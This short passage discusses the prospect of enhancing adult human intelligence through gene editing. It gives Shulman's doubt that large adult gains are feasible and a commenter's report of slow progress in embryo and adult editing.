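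Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for enhanced children to grow up. Shulman expected large gains in adults to be difficult, because many of the genes behind differences in intelligence act while the brain is developing. In the discussion under *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a commenter whose company develops gene editing for embryos and adults described significant progress over the previous year, including more efficient editing methods. But the work was slow, and the commenter had thought since 2023 that there probably wouldn't be enough time.
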